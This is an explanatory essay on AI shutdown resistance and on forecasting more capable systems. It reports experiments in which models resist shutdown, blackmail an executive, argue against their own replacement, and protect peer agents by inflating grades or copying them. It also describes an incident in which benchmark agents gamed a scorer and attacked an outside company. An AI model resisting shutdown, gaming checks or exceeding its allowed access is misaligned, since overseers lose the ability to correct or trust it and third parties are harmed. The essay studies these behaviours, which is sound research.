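*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell and three colleagues, proposed a design that gives the agent a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In it, a robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. In a numerical example, an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average if the owner knows the action's true value and decides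 correctly, because the owner permits the good action and stops the bad one. The robot gains from waiting because the owner's decision gives it information about its own goal.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that the robot can't always trust the owner to be rational. In the numerical version, if the owner presses the wrong button a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 37.5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, but that if the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

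A capable robot may lose that uncertainty by learning. Once it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.84 and waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth only about 9.40, so it stops waiting. That is fine if the robot's confidence is justified. But if its makers gave it a mistaken idea of how people's behaviour reveals what they want, it could become just as confident and be wrong, and the owner would no longer be able to stop it.

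Philosophers have made two more recent proposals. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making shutdown the agent's final goal and letting it reach that goal only by doing useful work. The danger is that it finds a quicker way to get people to turn it off, such as frightening them. Elliott Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer running time, while still preferring to do well in whatever time they have. Such an agent would not give anything up to delay or hasten a shutdown. The main difficulty is training an agent to have these unusual preferences and making sure they persist in situations unlike those it trained on.

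## Testing a system for self-preservation

Since 2025, several research teams have told language models that a shutdown was coming and recorded what the models did. Some complied and some interfered. The behaviour alone doesn't reveal the motive, because at least four explanations fit it:

- The model has a survival drive.
- The model has only an instrumental reason to keep running, such as an unfinished task.
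- The model is imitating human stories, in which a threatened computer usually fights back.
- The model has misread conflicting instructions. If a user asks for ten answers and then announces a shutdown after the third, the model may wrongly guess that the user cares more about the answers.

A researcher can separate these by changing one feature of the test and checking whether resistance changes with it.

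| Change to the test | Survival drive | Instrumental self-preservation | Imitation of stories | Misread instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Stops resisting | Still resists if the scene reads like a story | Stops resisting |
| The user says plainly that the shutdown matters more than the task | Still resists, if the drive is strong | Usually stops, because obeying is now part of the goal | Little change | Stops resisting |
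| The shutdown becomes permanent deletion | Resists more | No change, if the task was lost anyway | Resists more, because the scene is more dramatic | No change |
| Dull, routine details replace the dramatic ones | No change | No change | Resists less | No change |

None of these changes clearly distinguishes a model that is set on finishing its task from one that has misread its instructions. Letting the model ask the user which instruction matters more could do so. A model that was confused would probably ask and then comply, while one set on finishing regardless of the user's wishes might avoid asking.

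### The maths test

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The team counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

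Palisade then added a line telling the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this supports predictions of catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, and he thinks the problem lies mostly with Grok 4. That last point holds only for versions of the test where Palisade told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted shutdown about nine times in ten.

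Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind and read the model's reasoning to find out why it resisted. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than going straight on to the shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model was trying to hand in its answers first. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of the test.

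| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice arrives without warning | 7% |
| The user warns that a notice may come and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The user also says that the shutdown matters more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The user gives the same clear instructions, and says that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
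| The wording is the original one, but the shutdown comes after the model hands in its answers | 100% |

They also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each model, and both complied every time.

The last version is the best evidence against a survival drive. It differed from the first only in that the model had no unfinished work. Nobody had told the model that obeying mattered more than anything else, so a model that wanted to live for its own sake was just as free to resist. The replacement version is weaker evidence, because a model might dislike being wiped and still obey a very clear order.

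### Comparing two wordings

The second and third rows of that table have the same set-up but different user messages. Gemini failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs with the first message and in 0% with the second, which was clearer.

Chance can't explain a gap that size. With 160 failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably between 14 and 18%. With no failures in 1,000 runs, it is probably below 0.3%, because a model with a 0.3% failure rate would have a run of 1,000 without failures only about one time in twenty.

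The result is evidence against a strong survival drive, since a few sentences from the user were enough to overcome any such drive in every run. It is much less evidence against a weak one. A model could prefer to keep running but care more about clear instructions, just as an employee may badly want to stay at a party and still leave when the boss phones.

Imitation also becomes less likely, because the events that might remind the model of a story were the same in both versions. But the clearer message may have made the whole scene read less like a story, so the evidence against imitation is weaker.

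We'd expect this difference between the two wordings if the model had misread its instructions. We'd also expect it from instrumental self-preservation, because a model that pursues whatever goal its user sets has no reason to avoid the shutdown once the user says that the shutdown comes first. The difference therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

In the clearer message, Rajamanoharan and Nanda also explained both what to do and what mattered more. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown, and they counted those runs as failures. Some of the 16 points may therefore come from runs in which Gemini was trying to obey.

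They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the reasoning in the failed runs, and people checked a sample of its judgements. Without the warning, the reasoning in 33% of the failures raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, 89% did. The percentage rose because failures where this possibility didn't come up nearly disappeared, falling from about 620 to about 18 out of 1,000 runs, while failures where it did fell from about 310 to about 140.

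#### What the reanalysis settled

Readers of the post disagreed about how much this explains. One thought the original instructions were not very ambiguous, since a student told to take a quiz and give their pen to anyone who asks wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because the maths was trivially easy and the shutdown notice was sudden and strange. A player might well assume that getting round the notice was the point of the game.

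Another reader argued that the results show instrumental reasoning, which explicit instructions outweigh for now, and that training on long tasks could change that. Nanda answered that a model that adopts whatever goal the prompt gives it is very different from one that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. He thinks developers can manage the first kind by stating in the prompt that shutdown always takes precedence. His critic thinks the difference matters less, because almost any goal a user supplies will give the model a reason to avoid shutdown, and developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

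The maths test can't settle this, since it shows only that today's models respond to an instruction about one particular shortcut. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Palisade's own prompts to reproduce its finding that models interfere with shutdown. Their reanalysis undermines the popular interpretation that the models want to live, although they say it doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

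### The blackmail test

In another 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. In one version with 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

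As a control, the team also gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacements would have the same priorities and perform better. This left little instrumental reason to resist, but most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some didn't believe the claim about the replacement. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

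Imitation is a strong candidate explanation for the blackmail. The affair serves only as leverage in the emails, and the 5 p.m. deadline resembles a thriller plot. A model trained on many thrillers would predict blackmail as a likely next step, whether or not it had any preference against being shut down.

According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that blackmail and similar behaviour in earlier tests came largely from prompts stressing how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, the risk dropped to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never write prompts like that.

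*SchemeArena* (September 2026) supports the view that goals matter most. It varies one factor at a time in tests of scheming, which includes more than avoiding shutdown. Giving the model an explicit long-term goal raised the scheming rate to 74–81% in four models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Also adding pressure made little further difference. All four models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

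These findings are in some tension with Anthropic's control, in which models blackmailed without an explicit goal. The difference may come from the models or from other details of the prompts. Either way, the 96% figure is not the rate at which AI systems blackmail people in general.

Anthropic has since changed how it trains Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem surfaced in the Claude 4 models, the first that the company assessed for alignment during training. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test.

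What the zero blackmail rate shows depends on how Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on prompts very like the test cut the blackmail rate sharply but didn't improve the model's behaviour on a separate set of alignment tests. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve it, although neither looked anything like the tests. That is some evidence for imitation, since new stories changed what the model did when threatened. It isn't conclusive, because the training also taught the model reasons for acting well, and those could restrain a survival drive too.

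### What models say and what they choose

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained more on human ratings expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Many developers have since trained their models to deny any such wish, so neither expressing the wish nor denying it is good evidence of what a model would do.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) goes a little further by making a very small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. But the paper treats "keep" only as a response that resembles self-preservation, and says that it doesn't demonstrate a motive.

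Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, test for self-preservation without asking about survival. They give a model test scores for an AI system already in use and for a slightly better candidate, then ask whether to upgrade. The model answers once as the current system and once as the candidate. If it judges that a two-point improvement isn't worth the trouble, it should say so in both roles. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model argues for keeping the current system when it plays that system, and for replacing it when it plays the candidate.

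Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.5%, and a fast version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason before answering had 77.7%. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.1 had 20.3% and GPT-5.2 had 61.3%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role 25% of the time, which the researchers say hardly ever happened.

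Models playing the current system invented switching costs, then dismissed the same costs when they played the candidate. Models also judged the scenarios as outsiders. Their judgments as outsiders agreed much more with the candidate's than with the current system's, at least for the models with the highest rates, which suggests that the bias comes mostly from the system facing replacement.

The researchers also added single sentences to the prompts of two versions of a Qwen model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

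| Added to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The company's interests come before the model's | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Telling the model to accept replacement made it favour itself much less, but the version that answers directly still favoured itself in about a third of scenarios. A misreading can't easily explain that, and neither can a goal of finishing some task, because the model has no job that replacement would interrupt.

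Role-play can produce answers that look like self-preservation. The prompt tells the model that it is the system in use, and a model trained to stay in character may defend that system because the role calls for it. Its answer has no effect on the actual Qwen model. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not underlying motives.

They also show that a low rate isn't always good. In a version with real models and real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse scores. A company that asked it about upgrades would get consistent advice, but some of it would be bad.

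In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they picked. Models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting lists in alphabetical order, and more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. The study compared kinds of work, but a researcher could use the same approach to study shutdown. If a model took on a long, tedious job in order to keep running, with no task waiting for it, that would be much better evidence of a survival drive than a statement that it wanted to continue.

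### Protecting other models

A survival drive wouldn't by itself lead a model to protect a different model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so anyway. Each model was given routine work in a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent, where doing the work honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The instructions never mentioned protecting that agent. All eight models protected it at least sometimes, by inflating its grade, interfering with the shutdown or copying the agent elsewhere. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when it had a good working history with the other agent.

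The prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal, so the explanation that Google DeepMind gave for the earlier blackmail results doesn't carry over.

Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs with a peer present and 1% without. A desire to survive should have been there in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner", which sounds like either concern for the other agent or an imitation of film dialogue.

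Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores zero on the blackmail test, mostly refused such tasks openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Its training seems to have changed how it resists more than whether it objects, although people can deal with open refusal much more easily than secret resistance.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each model in each condition. In most scenarios, models again protected agents they had worked well with more than those they hadn't, but the size of the effect was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team didn't reproduce its own figures when it reran the model on the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

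The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. Potter's team had listed several possible causes, including role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve. Fortune (2026) also reports their suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity". The similar treatment of humans counts against solidarity. It fits a model that has learned to avoid hurting anyone, even when its user doesn't want it to hold back.

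More reasoning before answering made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect theirs less. Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily make a model behave better or worse.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

These experiments are all staged, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents did real damage to another company. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't lead to the flag.

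Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data there.

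The agents' motive seems to have been the score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify any agent that got the flag this way. They set out to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

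METR's account gives little evidence that the agents had a survival drive. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, and several crashed or ended their runs while passing useful information to the others. Someone who feared death wouldn't volunteer for that, but the agents may not have regarded the end of a run as death.

Instrumental reasoning about the agent's own score doesn't fully explain the sacrifices either. METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, much as in the experiments by Potter's team. The sacrifice was often small, though. Many agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen the flag, and other agents recruited them by arguing that they had no score left to lose. At least one agent declined, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack joined in, even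 though they recognised that it was out of bounds and unethical.

The incident didn't test how the agents would respond to being shut down. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs, and they seem to have had no warning. They might have resisted if they had known. But the attack didn't require a fear of death, so a forecaster who had prepared only for machines with that fear would have missed it.

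METR's investigation had limits. It relied on the agents' written reasoning, used AI agents to analyse records too long for people to read, and had no access to the internal model most involved. Its remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where noted. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that METR had far less access than air-crash investigators get.

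### Models that recognise a test

The agents in ExploitGym knew they were in a test, and much of the harm came from what they believed about the test. A system's recognition that it is being tested also distorts experiments meant to measure self-preservation, and can make the system seem either more or less inclined to preserve itself.

In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in an evaluation. This suggests that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. But in the maths test, suspecting a puzzle seems to have made Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to comply. So researchers can't assume that the true rate of resistance is higher or lower than the measured rate.

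Comparing runs by what the model wrote is also weak evidence, because runs in which the model writes "this is real" may differ in other ways. Telling the model that it is being tested is a cleaner method. Migliarini and colleagues added "This is an evaluation" to the prompt, and the rate for the Qwen model that reasons first fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the version that answers directly barely changed. They take this as a sign that reasoning models adjust when they detect a test. However, the 33.2% is an average over repeated runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so the 13.5-point drop could easily be noise.

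More realistic scenarios would help, but they are hard to create. For example, a real inbox is unlikely to contain both a company's plan to replace an AI system and evidence of an affair. Researchers can also run the test inside software that companies use. Potter's team did this and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved copies of the other agent.

A score of zero needs checking as well. It could mean that the model has no wish to avoid shutdown, that it recognised the test, that its training included something very similar, or that the test can't detect the wish. Researchers can check the last possibility with a *positive control*, here a model deliberately trained to value its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes such models. Their training examples contain arguments against shutdown based on lost context, working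 relationships and unfinished work. An AI auditor talks to the model for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a separate AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for staying on, but no refusal or deception.

The researchers trained a second version on answers that also recommend keeping the system running, but for practical reasons rather than any personal stake. The version trained to have a stake scored higher. Anyone designing a new shutdown test could try it on both versions before using it on a commercial model. If both get the same score, the test can't distinguish self-preservation from concern about inconveniencing the customer.

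## Forecasting a system more capable than the forecaster

Researchers could score the shutdown tests because they knew roughly what a model might do, such as comply, edit a script or threaten someone. A system far more capable than its testers might do something none of them had thought of. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about a mind with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge, whose account appears in the LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty*, came to think that extrapolation breaks down whenever we imagine intelligences greater than our own.

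Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with chess. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, must sometimes fail to predict its moves.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove a general version, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Both adverbs matter because a weak player can still guess some of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing a queen. Someone who owns a copy of Deep Blue can predict its every move by running the copy, but the owner and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise us by playing it better.

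### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the friend's next turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows the friend is trying to get there and trusts the friend to succeed.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down your probabilities, perhaps 60% for a knight move, 30% for a bishop move and 10% for an odd-looking pawn push. RandomBlue chooses its moves by drawing from your probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of who will win should be very different. If Deep Blue pushes the pawn, the push is probably better than you thought, but if RandomBlue does, you have no reason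 to think better of the move. If 5% of RandomBlue's moves are losing blunders, it has only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

Chess players forecast results with the Elo formula, in which d is one player's rating minus the other's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A rating advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. With 800 points the formula becomes 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 in a hundred games. A spectator who barely knows the rules can do this calculation, because it uses nothing about openings or tactics.

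A forecaster can predict that a much stronger chess program will win without predicting its moves, because the goal is known, someone has measured the program's advantage, and the rules define every legal move. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves. Nobody writes a language model's goals that way, so a forecaster has to infer them, partly by predicting the behaviour that the goals were supposed to help predict. Chess ratings are calculated from games already played, and calling a system "superhuman" doesn't provide an equivalent measurement.

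It is easy to overlook that chess has closed rules. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An agent with email and a command line isn't confined in this way. A forecast limited to the test software would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

A machine can also be hard to predict without being more capable than people. A fuller version of *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital, points out that an AI might search among strategies that people find hard to think about and still be less competent overall. Being surprised by a system is therefore weak evidence that it is more capable than we are.

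### Starting a rook down

Chess games played at *odds*, where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, can show how much a measured advantage depends on conditions. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to play this way, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the adapted versions on his home computers. He reported the rook results in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), Hikaru Nakamura's matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), and the queen-for-knight games in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

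| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Club players to international masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Nakamura, a leading fast player | 3 minutes | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
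| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | Lost 14–20 |

Kaufman turned the first two rows into ratings. In the long games, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that puts it about 155 points above its opponents, at 2321. In the short games it scored 75% against much stronger players, which gives a rating of 2909. The handicap was the same and Leela moved quickly in both settings, yet the ratings differ by almost 600 points, mainly because the people had far more time to think in the long games. Using the rating from the short games to forecast a long one would greatly overestimate Leela's score.

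The grandmaster Awonder Liang's match against Leela at knight odds shows the same effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he won one game, drew seven and lost six. He lost six of the ten fastest games and none of the four slower ones. Kaufman estimates that in long games a player rated about 2400 would break even if Leela started without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would if it started without a knight.

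A large enough handicap beats superior skill, but the size needed keeps growing. For decades, nearly everybody assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer. In the queen-for-knight challenge, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of two fast speeds, and only Xiong finished ahead. Anyone who relies on a resource advantage over a machine, such as control of its network access or money, needs to keep measuring how much that advantage still helps.

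Odds games also show how a forecaster can be wrong about a goal that looks obvious. Leela's odds versions often choose moves that an ordinary engine would rate as inferior. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is the safest strategy, but a player who spots a pattern in the opponent's choices can win more by exploiting it. The odds versions also avoid even trades, since being behind 8 units of material to 9 is better than being behind 4 to 5.

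They don't always play for a win, either. When far behind, they usually accept a draw by repeating moves. In the forum thread where Kaufman reported Nakamura's match, an amateur said he had drawn five of his fourteen rook-odds games, and in the ones he posted he mostly shuffled his king back and forth behind a wall of pawns. Leela's goal is basically to win, but knowing that isn't enough to predict how many games will be drawn.

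Some limits apply to any machine. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and problems that no program can solve in general. Experiments on living things or whole societies take time, unless a simulation can replace them. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds chaos, the exponential growth of small errors, which makes weather forecasts useless after about ten days. If errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

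These limits rule out omnipotence, but they rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues mention that the list leaves open whether ageing can be cured or the pre-industrial climate restored. Most of the limits also apply to people, and a machine can be far more capable than us without coming close to any of them.

### Ants and anteater farms

Chess has a goal that both players can state. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers a case where the weaker side can't describe what it should ask for. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them and that the humans obey perfectly. He then writes short memoirs from these humans' perspective to see how well the ants do.

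In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, they don't know what to do because they have only ever worked on tasks that ants understand. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies, and spear them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

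Restricting the humans also limits how much they can help the ants. Humans who may only give information, whom Conitzer compares to Bengio's Scientist AI, can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans who may take only actions that ants recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer finds none of the arrangements completely satisfactory.

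It's doubtful how far this applies to AI. Language models learned from human writing, so they start out with our concepts of farming, consent and cheating, whereas humans didn't learn to think from ants. Unlike ants, people can also understand an anteater farm and forbid it, and they can learn new concepts. A doctor from 1700, for example, could learn the basics of infection in an afternoon.

For the analogy to hold, a machine would need options that people couldn't understand even after a patient explanation. Conitzer says he can't give a direct example because he is human. His best evidence is quantum physics, which physicists still don't understand intuitively after a century. But engineers build lasers with it and hospitals decide when to use them, so people can often judge what something will do without understanding intuitively how it works.

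There are also reasons to take the analogy seriously. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form abstractions because they communicate slowly and have to compress what they know. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may not need the same abstractions. Training on human text seems to give models our abstractions to some degree, but nobody knows whether that is enough. Reinforcement learning could also lead a system away from these abstractions, because it rewards results whether or not people have a word for the method.

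Our concepts can stop fitting new situations long before those situations become incomprehensible. When ventilators let a heart keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped, doctors had to decide what "dead" meant. An AI told never to let a patient die would face many more cases like that, some of them before any person had thought about them. So the milder version of Conitzer's problem seems likely, while the extreme version depends on how far machines' abilities exceed ours.

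Conitzer suspects that most AI alignment researchers have a less extreme system in mind, perhaps one that beats people through speed or a few special abilities. He finds such a system more realistic than one that is smarter than us in every way but only slightly.

### Four ways to forecast

A forecaster who can't follow a system's reasoning can still use several methods. Suppose a company tells an agent to make a program pass its automated tests by Friday, but one test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it.

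One method is to ask what a rational agent with the system's goals and information would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. An agent that wants to pass the tests will probably tamper with the faulty one, while an agent that wants a working program will report the mistake. Yudkowsky uses this method to forecast where the drive to the airport ends, and it can predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The method is failing when the system ignores an easy and safe route to its supposed goal, or when the forecaster has to invent another goal after every surprise. For instance, wanting a high score doesn't fully explain the sacrifices in the Hugging Face attack.

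The forecaster could instead treat the agent as a human-like character, predicting, for example, that it will report a mistake because a conscientious engineer would. This method predicts manner and moral hesitation well, and also oddities such as Claude's claim about wearing a navy blue blazer. However, there is no human precedent for choices that only software faces, such as whether to start ten thousand copies of itself. The clearest sign that the method is failing is that the agent behaves the same when the character in its prompt changes.

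Forecasters can extrapolate from weaker models without a theory of the agent. If three successive versions tampered with faulty tests in 8%, 4% and 2% of runs, the next might do so in about 1%. Extrapolation gives numbers, which the other methods seldom do, and it works as long as each version resembles the last. It can fail abruptly when that stops being true. Extrapolating from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, would have missed the jump that followed within six months. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence may be very different from anything extrapolated from today's systems. Extrapolation can also fail unnoticed, if newer models tamper less only because they recognise the experiment. Tampering would then be more common in records of customer use than in laboratory tests.

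Researchers can also study the system's internals. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion-like patterns inside Claude affect how often it cheats, so a rise in "desperate" activity as Friday approaches would be a warning. This approach can reveal a tendency before the agent acts on it. It also avoids part of Vinge's problem, because researchers might learn a system's goal without being able to follow its plan. But they can so far interpret only fragments of a large network. They should distrust an internal signal if suppressing it leaves the behaviour unchanged, or if the behaviour appears without it.

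The most useful experiment is one where the methods make different predictions. Here, if we assume the agent's goal is to pass the tests, the intentional stance predicts tampering, while the character method predicts an honest report. A few dozen runs with a faulty test would show which description fits this agent better.

### A forecast for an agent that outperforms every software engineer

Suppose a company announces such an agent. In a blind trial of 100 programming jobs, each lasting up to a month, clients compared the agent's work with that of the best engineer the company could find, and preferred the agent's 95 times. The company built the agent from a language model, then trained it with a great deal of reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. The company has published no other tests.

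The confidence levels in the table are judgements, and another careful forecaster might put some of them ten or twenty points higher or lower.

| Judgement | Confidence | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| It wins the next comparison on a similar job | 95% | It loses four of the next 20 |
| It finds security flaws better than a typical professional | 90% | It misses flaws that researchers have planted in unfamiliar programs |
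| It gives competent advice on a routine contract | 80% | It makes basic errors on newly written contracts |
| It beats every contract lawyer | 15% | It wins a blind trial like the programming one |
| It stops when told that stopping matters more than the job | 97% each time | It refuses five times in 50 |
| It stops at once after an unexplained notice in mid-job | 50% | Almost any result from 20 trials |
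| It wants to keep running for its own sake | 5% | It resists after finishing the job, in a dull setting, with a copy ready to take over |
| It interprets vague requests better than most engineers | 85% | Clients complain about misunderstandings more often than they do with engineers |
| It does what the client meant when a loophole would score as well and nobody is checking | 60% | Its record on jobs with deliberate loopholes |
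| Its explanations let engineers predict what its programs will do | 65% | Engineers predict no better after reading them |

A programming agent that beats the best engineer in 95% of comparisons has an Elo advantage of about 510 points. Against an engineer rated 200 points below the best, it should win about 98% of comparisons. That calculation assumes that the new jobs resemble those in the trial. An engineer who has maintained a client's system for ten years knows things that nobody wrote down, and the trial didn't measure that advantage. The agent will probably succeed at a given job, but nobody can say which design it will choose.

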